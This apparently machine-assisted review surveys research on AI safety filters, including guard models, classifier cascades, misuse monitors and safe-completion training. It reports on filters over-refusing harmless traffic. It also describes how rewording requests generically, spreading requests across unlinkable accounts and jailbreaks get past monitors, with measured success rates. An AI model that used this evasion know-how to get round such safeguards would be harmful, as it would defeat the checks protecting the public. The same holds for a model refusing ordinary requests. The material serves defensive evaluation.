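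So training data can make a small model sensitive to a chosen word. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the sensitivities in released models arose in the same way. A model could acquire some of its sensitivity from ordinary text, where alarming words already appear in distinctive contexts.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, compared published versions of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, from successive stages of its training. Before instruction training, the model seldom refused, and the usual method found no direction that controlled refusal. Such a direction was present after the first stage of instruction training and had a larger effect in later versions. Because the stages differed in both data and methods, the comparison cannot show which aspect of training was responsible. It also concerns refusal in general rather than reactions to particular words.

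Labunets also trained the model to refuse harmless chemistry questions and varied the number of different first words in the refusals. Refusal depended less on a single direction when the openings were more varied. Repeated openings may therefore contribute to both a concentrated refusal direction and the false refusals that *Refuse without Refusal* measured, although nobody has tested the two effects together. Zhang and colleagues suggest a more direct experiment in which their vocabulary scan is repeated at intervals during safety training to see when the sensitivity appears.

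All of these studies used open models, most of them small, although Chua and colleagues also analyzed models with about 70 billion weights. The studies do not establish whether the strongest commercial models have a similar shared direction. Outsiders can run the word-replacement tests on those models because the tests need only replies, but measuring the direction requires access to activations. The developers have that access, and Anthropic already screens its models' traffic with a probe that reads activations.

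## Tests of filters around the model

Outsiders can't read the activations of commercial models, but anyone can download several guard models and test them directly. Generic rewording removes information from a message, so a filter that reads more of the conversation has more chances to find that information elsewhere. A useful test reports both a filter's recall, which is the share of harmful texts it catches, and its false positive rate.

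### Filters that read one text

A word-list filter lets through any synonym missing from its list, so it hardly needs an experiment. To find out whether a guard model responds to more than vocabulary, researchers reword a text without changing its meaning and see whether the model classifies it differently.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, ran this test on six guard models: two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. They took language models' answers to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about subtle hate speech, and had a small language model reword each answer several times. The same model then discarded any rewording it judged to have changed the meaning. Each guard model scored every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with 0.5 as the dividing line.

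The label flip rate is the share of texts for which at least one rewording with the same meaning changes a guard model's verdict. The table splits this rate by the score of the original text: confidently unsafe (0.25 or below), confidently safe (0.75 or above), or ambiguous. Model sizes are in billions of weights.

| Guard model | Flip rate, confidently unsafe | Flip rate, ambiguous | Flip rate, confidently safe |
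| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

Flips among ambiguous texts are unsurprising, because a score of 0.48 needs only a small change to cross the threshold. Flips among texts first rated confidently unsafe matter more, because the filter then passes them. Fewer than 1% of texts flipped the other way, from confidently safe to unsafe.

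These rates overstate the chance that any one rewording changes the verdict, because one flip is enough to count the whole set as flipped. The rates for unsafe texts may also come from small samples. The smaller Granite Guardian's unrounded rate of 35.71% matches 5 texts in 14, and the smaller ShieldGemma's 53.12% matches 17 in 32.

Some of the rewordings probably did change the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested their judge on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close paraphrases by the human ratings. Accepting only the pairs it was most confident about raised that share to 92%, but the judge then found only 6.5% of the true paraphrases. In one example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence allows authorised visitors and the first doesn't,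 so the change in score isn't clearly a mistake. Other cases are plain errors. One guard model scored the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at only 0.41, presumably because of the word "unsafe".

Pinneri and Louizos reworded answers rather than requests, so their flip rates don't measure how a filter treats a reworded request. The two kinds of rewording are related, because a model asked a question in neutral terms may well reply in neutral terms.

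*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found much steadier verdicts when it reworded instructions given to guard models that supervise AI agents. The rewordings were typing errors, four styles written by language models and a human paraphrase. The researchers subtracted a placebo rate because verdicts sometimes change for reasons other than the rewording. Rewording then changed the verdicts of general-purpose guards by at most 1.4 percentage points. Two guards built specially for agents changed by 1.8 and 3.5 points, and translating the instructions into other languages had two to three times as much effect on them. In some small guards, style affected the false positive rate, but in no consistent direction. Polite, wordy phrasing lowered it by 4.8 points in one guard and raised it by 3.0 in another.

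Some of the gap between the two studies probably comes from how they counted, since one subtracted a placebo and the other counted any flip in a set. Making an instruction terse or polite also differs from replacing an alarming word with a neutral one.

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, the monitors were less likely to catch the softer versions that the model was more likely to answer. Earlier evaluations missed this because they did not check whether the protected model would have answered.

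If a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests, a monitor that flags those 80 and 10 of the other 20 has a recall of 90%, but it catches only half of the requests the model would have answered. A developer choosing between monitors needs the second figure, which depends on the model as well as the monitor.

### Training for consistency

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guard models to give all rewordings of a text the same score. For each set of rewordings, they picked a target score and penalised the model for its distance from it:

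penalty = average over the set of |score of the rewording − target|

The target comes from the model's own scores, so nobody has to label the texts. But the mean of those scores can be a poor target. Suppose a guard model, whose higher scores mean safer, gives four rewordings of a harmful text scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.90. The mean is 0.41, so training towards it would pull three correct scores up towards the outlier. In the experiment, training towards the mean tended to push scores upwards. This produced fewer flips because the models rated nearly everything safe, and their accuracy fell slightly.

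In the method that Pinneri and Louizos recommend, the target depends on how the scores are distributed. If a few scores are unusually high, the target is the 25th percentile, which is about 0.24 in this example. If a few are unusually low, it is the 75th percentile. For a balanced set, it is the 40th percentile, which is slightly more cautious than the median.

Consistency training lowered the average flip rate in all six models. It fell from 45% to 25% in the larger Llama Guard, for example, and from 35% to 7% in the smaller ShieldGemma. Accuracy on a separate set of answers with human labels rose by 1 to 3 percentage points in five of the models and barely changed in the sixth. However, the two ShieldGemma models were still right only 49% of the time, no better than chance.

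The researchers also tested styles not included in the training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. These were harder for the original models, which changed their verdicts on 6% to 50% of the confidently safe texts. Training reduced verdict changes among confidently unsafe texts in all six models, but increased them among confidently safe texts in three. In the larger Granite Guardian, the rate for confidently safe texts rose from 19% to 27%.

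The flip rate for a confidence group can also fall without any verdict changing. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident models, moves scores towards 0.5 but never across it, so it changes no verdicts. In the ShieldGemma models, it still cut the flip rate for ambiguous texts from about 50% to 3%, because it moved texts between confidence groups. A developer comparing guard models therefore needs the overall flip rate as well as the rate for each group.

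### Questions and answers together

Anthropic's first system used one classifier for requests and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained them from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary language. For example, explaining school chemistry is permitted, and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model wrote sample requests and answers for each subject, and the researchers paraphrased, translated and disguised them. Adding more kinds of variation generally improved the classifiers. The answer classifier updated its score after every token, so it could stop a reply partway through.

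The best-known results for this system come from two versions, and neither version achieved all of them. The first was a prototype that Anthropic opened to outside testers, offering up to $15,000 for a successful attack. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total trying to find a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained such a method, even when an answer with half the detail of an unprotected model's counted as success. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product.

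The second version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects. It blocked 95% of automated attacks that the researchers had kept out of training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and it applies only to classifiers for chemical weapons. Classifiers built in the same way for a broader set of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic.

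Rewording harmful questions in innocuous terms was one of the two main approaches in the testers' most successful reports. Sharma and colleagues attribute much of that success to their own grading, and think many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied.

They also ran a random sample of the testers' prompts on several versions of the system. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of the prompts, and ordinary safety training lowered this only to 14%. Adding the request classifier cut it to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is surprisingly low for a model that refuses nothing. The researchers think the testers had changed the meaning of many questions while trying to get them past the safeguards, so the model's answers did not supply what the original questions had asked for.

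*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how Anthropic later replaced this pair with an exchange classifier, which first checks the request and then, as the model writes, keeps checking the answer together with the request.

Paid testers again tried to break each new version, this time with eight forbidden questions. Anthropic counted it as a serious failure when one method got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. The paper compares four systems and measures their computation relative to the older design.

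| System | Test queries | Serious failures | Failures per million queries | Live traffic refused | Relative extra computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

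The exchange classifier's failure rate was less than half that of the older system, but two failures are too few to establish a real difference. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about four failures in 226,000 queries, and two or fewer about one time in five. The combined results of the three newer systems are stronger evidence, with 8 failures in about 993,000 queries compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. But Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions between rounds, so the comparison is rough.

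The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced. Anthropic reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier reads all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a better one. The first stage can be oversensitive because a false alarm there only triggers a second check. The first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore cost about 43% as much as running the second classifier on all traffic, and the first classifier accounted for about 77% of the cascade's cost.

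The paid testers found no method that got full answers to all eight questions from the cascade. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty programme did find such methods, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. Failure counts from a bounty programme therefore depend on who takes part and can't show what a determined expert would achieve.

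The final version replaced the first-stage classifier with a probe, which needs far less computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. In tests on recorded attacks, the probe nearly matched a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers.

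Even if a probe and a separate classifier make different errors, both could miss requests that the protected model fails to refuse. The probe reads that model's activations, so it may fail on the same requests as the model. The tests did not measure this overlap.

Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious failure, after 30 hours of work. If the older system added 23.7% to computation, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, close to Anthropic's rounded figure of 1%.

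Refusals improved by less than the drop from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% in 2026 suggests, because Anthropic's own version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic on the 2026 measure. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate ones, but it had fewer serious failures and needed much less computation.

### Rare harm and false alarms

A false positive rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but whether most flags are correct depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 10 are harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest:

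correct flags = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false flags = 0.0005 × 999,990 ≈ 500

share of flags that are correct = 9.5 / 509.5 ≈ 1.9%

About 98 of every 100 flags are therefore mistakes. The 95% and the 0.05% come from different Anthropic systems, and the 10 in a million is an assumption. The next table varies the assumptions but holds the 95% fixed.

| Harmful requests per million | Harmless requests flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
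| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.38% | 3,800 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 500 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 50 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 500 | 66% |

A better catch rate would barely change the result. With only 10 harmful requests among a million, even a filter that caught all of them would also raise about 500 false flags. When harmful requests are this rare, most of the improvement has to come from fewer false flags or from a second check of flagged requests. A drop in the catch rate would also be hard to notice. If generic rewording halved that filter's catch rate, the total would fall only from about 510 flags to 505.

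False alarms also affect some users more than others, which the average doesn't show. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers affected chemistry questions more than ordinary conversation, so a chemist might trigger the filter every week while most users never do. In June 2026, Fable 5's filters, which had a wide safety margin in biology, flagged even the question "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

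A false flag that interrupts one answer wastes a little of a user's time, but one that closes an account does much more harm, so developers can use less accurate checks if the flags only lead to a closer look. Anthropic has done this since June 2026 with a system called self-assessment, in which Claude judges the safety of a conversation after replying. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Fable 5 it finds 78% of the conversations flagged by a more expensive classifier, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. If 10 conversations in a million were harmful, a 1% rate would produce about 10,000 false flags for every 8 correct ones. Self-assessment doesn't block anything by itself, and Anthropic uses its flags for further investigation.

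The 78% measures agreement with another classifier. A harmful conversation worded so blandly that both of them miss it would not lower the figure.

### Monitors that read many requests

Tests of stateful monitors usually report the AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1.

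Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a test from questions about biology and computer security. The harmful cases came from questions that cautious models refused, and the harmless ones from questions on similar subjects that models almost always answered. The team split both kinds into smaller requests and gave them to a guard model one at a time. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 on the split requests, not much better than guessing, compared with 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. Training it on some of the benchmark's data raised its AUC to 0.76 on the split requests, still below the 0.89 it reached on jailbreaks.

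The researchers then simulated users, each with 10 to 400 past requests. Their monitor kept up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests, however old, and judged them together. A monitor that reads only the most recent requests will lose an early warning sign once enough harmless messages follow it.

| Model judging the requests | AUC, one request at a time | AUC, with the user's history |
| --- | --- | --- |
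| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on the benchmark | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model gained more, probably because finding a pattern across 30 requests takes more reasoning than labelling one. But false positives still rose considerably when harmful requests made up only a small part of a user's traffic, which is the base-rate problem within a single account. The simulated histories were random mixtures of requests, while a real person's requests usually relate to each other. Real histories might therefore be easier to interpret, or they might produce more false positives, for example when a toxicologist asks about poisons every day.

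In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) also tested when a monitor raises the alarm. They assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In some, the user led the agent towards a harmful goal over several requests. In others, the harmful instruction came through a tool, for example in an email the agent had opened.

Each harmful transcript has a marked harm window. If an agent agrees to copy a confidential customer list and later emails it to a competitor, the window runs from the agreement to the email. A flag before the window may interrupt innocent work, and a flag after it comes too late to prevent the harm.

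The researchers compared 17 monitor configurations. The table shows how four of them, all using the same Gemma 4 model, performed on transcripts where the user supplied the harmful goal. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor read and judged | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
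| The current message only | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole history, judging all messages | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole history, judging the agent's actions | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant quotations from the history | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. Giving monitors more history also helped less than the results from Brown and colleagues might suggest, since a monitor given only the current message already had an AUC of 0.90. This is probably because Pramod and colleagues showed their monitors the agent's actions, which can be incriminating even when every request sounds innocent.

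On the transcripts with instructions hidden in a tool's output, the monitor that judged all messages had an AUC of only 0.52. Judging the agent's actions, with the same history, raised the AUC to 0.99. This is a reason to monitor a model's actions as well as the user's requests, because a user can reword a request in generic terms more easily than change the actions needed to carry it out.

With most of the models tested, monitors that judged actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. A user could therefore be investigated for a request the model had already refused.

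A single language model wrote the transcripts behind these results and simulated the tools. Other language models marked where the harm began, and two of them chose the same message in 67.5% of the 40 transcripts they both marked. The limit of 10% false positives is 200 times the rate at which Anthropic's final system flagged traffic. In a million transcripts, 10 of them harmful, a monitor at that limit could raise 100,000 false alarms.

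### Accounts that cannot be linked

Keeping a history for each user helps only if the service can tell which requests come from the same user. Comparing activity across all accounts is one way around this problem. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that groups similar transcripts as they arrive and sends only the rare suspicious group to a language model, which reads the transcripts together. It caught more cyberattacks spread over many accounts than a comparable standard monitor did, and caught them earlier, while adding almost no delay for most traffic. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who works hard at disguise can still hide evidence and finish part of a task.

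In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked what an ideal monitor could do if nothing showed that an attacker's accounts belonged together. The monitor has a record of every request and exact information about the help each answer would give, but no information about which answers will end up with the same person. Ordinary users often want the same individual pieces of help as the attacker, so blocking a piece also blocks some of those users.

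The result depends on how those ordinary users appear to the service. If they have long-standing accounts and the attacker uses new ones, the monitor can refuse sensitive help to new accounts and stop most attacks at little cost. If ordinary users also arrive through new accounts that look like the attacker's, the monitor has no basis for treating the two differently. For an attacker who tries each request once, the lowest achievable success rate is then

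success rate = max(0, 1 − B / D)

where B is the expected number of harmless requests that the monitor blocks and D is the number that it would have to block to stop every harmful task.

In the researchers' data, 11,393 harmless requests asked for the same help as the attacks. Stopping every task would mean blocking 1,998 of them, or about 17.5%. A monitor that may block only 1% of them, or about 114, could lower the attacker's success rate only to about 94%. If the attacker can try again after a block, the chance of success approaches 100% with more attempts, even against the best possible monitor. The attacker learns from each block what doesn't work, but the monitor gets no feedback on whether it blocked an attacker or an ordinary user.

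Sun and colleagues also tested ten actual policies on 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked directly. One policy grouped similar requests across accounts and sent suspicious groups to a judge, much like the monitor described above. Another was given an exact list of what each request would provide. The policies were allowed to block at most 1% of the harmless requests for the same help and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded those limits. On kinds of task that were not in the defences' training data, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time with one attempt and every time with two.

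The researchers deliberately made detection difficult. For each piece of help, they rotated which of several equivalent requests belonged to the attacker, so no monitor could use clues in the wording. Real attackers may leave such clues, or pay for several accounts with the same card. The tasks were also synthetic, so the experiment can't measure how many real attackers could keep their accounts from being linked.

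Unlike the impossibility results about undecidable rules, this limit comes from missing information, and more computation doesn't remove it. Reading the model's draft answers doesn't either, because an answer looks the same whoever receives it. Sun and colleagues conclude that a service needs other evidence or controls, such as reliable links between accounts, a real cost for opening new ones, or control over how people use the answers. Verified access programmes provide reliable links between accounts for some users. Stronger identity checks make an attacker's accounts easier to connect, but they also reduce privacy and shut out people who can't or won't prove who they are.

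## How much useful content the answers keep

A request can get past every filter and still receive a useless answer. Answers on dangerous subjects are hard to check because few people have the expertise to judge them. Researchers also need to know how well the same model would have answered if it had never learned to refuse, because a bad answer may mean either that the reworded request confused the model or that the model knew little about the subject to begin with.

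### Harmless questions with known answers

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions that are easy to mark, such as school mathematics problems and multiple-choice biology questions. They gave some models a standing instruction to decline the subject and gave others extra training on examples of refusals. They then applied eight bypass methods and marked the answers.

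They also tested a commercial model's existing safety training. They used GPT-4o to reword mathematics problems to involve counting alarming objects, without changing the arithmetic, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. Because odd wording might cause mistakes by itself, they also had GPT-4o rewrite the problems with unicorns and magic potions, and kept only those that the tested model could still solve in that form.

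They measured the loss relative to the accuracy of a model that had not learned to refuse:

loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

The accuracy after a bypass counts only the questions that the model answered. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 problems before it learns to refuse. When it receives altered requests, it answers 80 and gets 36 right, or 45%. The loss in accuracy is (90 − 45) / 90, or 50%. Someone who needs all 100 solutions loses 60%, because they get 36 correct ones instead of 90.

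Across five benchmarks, the loss of useful content ranged from almost nothing to 92%, even among methods that prevented refusals about equally well. Since some methods caused almost no loss, the models must have kept their abilities when they learned to refuse, and most of the loss came from how the requests were altered.

The type of question limits how large the measured loss can be. A model that guesses on four-option questions scores about 25%, so if it originally scored 75%, losing all its knowledge would cut its score from 75% to 25%, a loss of only 67%. The 92% loss came from mathematics, where a guess is hardly ever right.

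*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers, also reported large losses. A score on a science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one kind of obfuscation and to 49% under another, relative losses of 56% and 34%.

### Smaller losses in stronger models

Four months later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreak methods on five Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. Most of the methods came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. The five benchmarks were multiple-choice tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning, mainly in biology. On average, accuracy fell by 33.1% (20.4 percentage points) for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and by 7.7% (7.1 points) for Opus 4.6 with its longest thinking time.

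For each method, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and reported the best result. A determined person might do the same, but someone who asked only once would probably get an answer that kept less of the useful content.

The loss was also larger on tests that require more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each test requires by comparing a model's scores with and without reasoning before answering. Reasoning added 25 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but only 1 point on a biology test that mostly checks recall. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on the recall test. Five benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern, especially since they also differ in subject and length. In a preliminary experiment with an agent task, some of the methods reduced the performance of a version of Opus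 4.6 by an average of 40%, so the loss may be larger on long tasks than on single questions.

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on altered requests producing poor answers when they make a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to deploy. The average over 28 methods also understates the danger, since an attacker can choose the best one. The method that was best at evading Anthropic's classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's performance by about 2%. The results of Nikolić and colleagues are still good evidence about the older models they tested, but they no longer support a general claim that a bypass ruins the answer. Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.6, and if the trend has continued, those models lose even less performance.

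The trend may not hold for generic rewording, which neither team set out to measure. In most of these tests, the prompt still contained the whole question in some form, and stronger models were better at recovering it. No model can recover a detail the user left out, such as which of 16 possible faults the washing machine has.

### Questions that leave out detail

The closest evidence on vague wording comes from harmless research questions. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search the web and scientific papers and write long answers with references. To learn what people leave out, they asked three junior researchers to use one of these agents for two weeks and to rephrase any question that got an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 cases, the final question added information missing from the first. This included limits on scope,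 such as a time period or place, in 45% of these cases, technical terms in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%.

A language model then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks, and two of the researchers checked its work. One of these changes, replacing technical terms with generic words, is the closest match to generic rewording. In a question about two kinds of painkiller, for example, "COX-2 inhibitors" became "enzyme inhibitors". Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well it answered the original question.

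| Benchmark | Agent | Complete question | Generic terms | All three kinds of detail removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.791 | 0.565 | 0.294 |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.610 | 0.449 | 0.215 |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi | 0.840 | 0.624 | 0.334 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 0.477 | 0.438 | 0.308 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.524 | 0.496 | 0.377 |
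| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi | 0.438 | 0.395 | 0.207 |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 0.457 | 0.358 | 0.258 |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.391 | 0.325 | 0.214 |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi | 0.431 | 0.350 | 0.259 |

Replacing terms with generic ones lowered the scores by 5% to 29%, and removing everything lowered them by 26% to 65%. On ScholarQA-Bench, the effect of generic terms was small and statistically significant only for DR Tulu. The percentages for generic terms are approximate because only 238 of the 500 ResearchQA questions contained a term to replace, so the columns may average over different questions. The significance tests compared each question with its own reworded version.

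The effect of rewording on a single question depends on whether the remaining words still identify the subject. One question was about how temperature affects the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that catches tiny worms. When the name became "a fungus", DR Tulu discussed other species and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Another question was about how treating zeolite with sodium hydroxide helps it purify biogas. The generic version mentioned only "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent", but DR Tulu still discussed both substances, probably because few others fit the description. Its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84, though a single rise like this may be chance.

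The share of references that supported the claims attached to them did not change significantly, even when all the detail was removed from the requests. The agents had written properly referenced answers to broader or different questions, so a reader who checked only the references would not have noticed that these answers were weaker.

The agents could ask for the missing information but seldom did. With all the detail removed, GPT-5.4 asked the user a question in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the benchmark, and the other two agents did so in at most 2%. In 48% to 93% of runs, the agent showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When an agent noticed and stated an assumption, its score usually fell further than when it had not noticed, perhaps because agents notice the gap mainly in the vaguest questions.

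Many benchmark questions are vague too. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to find questions with more than one reasonable reading in four common benchmarks. The model flagged 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a quiz collection, and 53% in FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored significantly lower on the flagged questions. The question in the paper's title doesn't specify the championship, the year or the measure of wealth. GPT-4o answered Leicester City, while the benchmark's answer was Manchester City.

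The researchers then had a model rewrite the flagged questions to be specific. GPT-4o's score on one benchmark rose from 34.6% to 51.8%, and scores improved for seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. These gains are an upper limit, because the rewriting model had access to the correct answers and may have added clues. The flagging model's labels matched existing labels only 71% of the time on one test set and 77% on another.

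A model can therefore score poorly on a vague question even when it knows the answer to the specific one. In a test of harmful requests, a poor answer to a generic version could also result from the vague wording, and the test would then be weak evidence of what the model would reveal to someone who supplied the detail.

### Removing personal details

Privacy tools make requests less specific by deleting or generalising a user's personal details before sending the prompt to a company's model. Their designers measure how much less useful the answers become.

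Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, searched for the most private version of each prompt that still worked. For each detail, they could delete it, generalise it (turning "New York" into "a city in the U.S."), or keep it. In everyday prompts sent to GPT-5, they deleted 85.7% of the details and generalised 8.6% without an automated judge rating the answer worse. For a very small model with half a billion weights, the figures were 19.3% and 11.0%. On medical and legal questions with known answers, GPT-5 still answered correctly with 97.1% of the details deleted.

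These results don't necessarily contradict the large losses in Wen and colleagues' experiment, because different information was missing. Zhou and colleagues removed names, dates, places and similar details, which the task often doesn't need, and put them back into the answers to everyday prompts before judging them. They also used only medical and legal questions that all nine of their models had answered correctly five times in a row, so the questions were fairly easy for the models. The search tested each version against the model, so it shows how much can be removed when somebody already knows which details matter. Models asked to predict this in advance tended to generalise details that they could have deleted.

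In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the loss in answer quality from removing personal information depends heavily on the task. They took 384 prompts, each with five personal statements, and removed one statement at a time. They scored the answers with a reward model, a model that rates answers roughly as people would. When the user wanted a task carried out, removing information about relationships lowered the score by 14.25, while removing health information raised it by 0.19. The scale has no natural unit, so these numbers are mainly useful for comparison with each other.

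They also tried replacing details with invented ones. For health information in those same tasks, deleting details scored 14.04 higher than replacing them, apparently because the invented details led the model to solve a problem the user didn't have. In conversations where users wanted personal support, replacement scored slightly better. A true but general description, such as "a chronic illness", avoids sending the model to the wrong problem because it is less misleading than naming the wrong illness.

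Liu and colleagues built a small model that runs on the user's own device, edits the prompt and puts the private details back into the reply. In the mode that favours usefulness, a judge rated the result at least as good as the answer to the unedited prompt in 86.8% of cases. In the mode that favours privacy, 40.5% of the sensitive statements still reached the company's model. Because these figures come from different modes, they don't show that a user can get that level of usefulness and privacy at the same time.

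Medical questions are harder to reword usefully when the answer depends on the private details. *Need to Know* (2026) compares several ways of rewriting questions for privacy, on a scale where 100 means as useful as a large model's answer to the unedited question. The best average for any protected method was 80.5, but with the same local model the score on medical questions was 66.7. That local model scored 60.7 when answering the unedited medical questions alone, so sending the edited questions to a much stronger model added only 6 points.

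### Partial answers as a policy

Answers may also lack detail because developers increasingly train models to give general information on a sensitive subject and withhold the steps that would let somebody act on it.

In August 2025, OpenAI described its version of this policy, which it used to train GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that earlier models learned to either answer fully or refuse, depending on how they judged the user's intention. One of them, o3, answered a technical request but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information. The newer training evaluates the answer instead. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. However the request is worded, an answer breaks the rules on illicit behaviour if it would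 materially lower the barrier to harmful action.

During the later stage of training, the model earns a reward for each answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The next table applies the formula, with invented scores, to a request for help opening a washing machine's sealed electrical unit, a job the manufacturer reserves for engineers.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
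| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full instructions for opening the unit | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| What the unit does, signs that it is faulty, and how to find an engineer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Because the scores are multiplied, a clearly unsafe answer scores low however helpful it is, and a bare refusal also scores low. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as clearly explaining why the model is declining or suggesting a safer alternative.

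This training should make wording matter less, but OpenAI's policy deliberately keeps some sensitivity to it. If users say that they want to cause harm, the model should refuse to give them even general information that it would give to others. Leaving out that statement can therefore still turn a refusal into an answer, though the answer should contain only that general information.

OpenAI compared o3 with GPT-5's reasoning version on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. In a separate test on biology, automated graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Since the two models differ in many other ways, OpenAI also trained a pair of smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The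 new method improved safety on dual-use prompts and kept it about the same on malicious ones, apart from a small decline on those about illicit behaviour.

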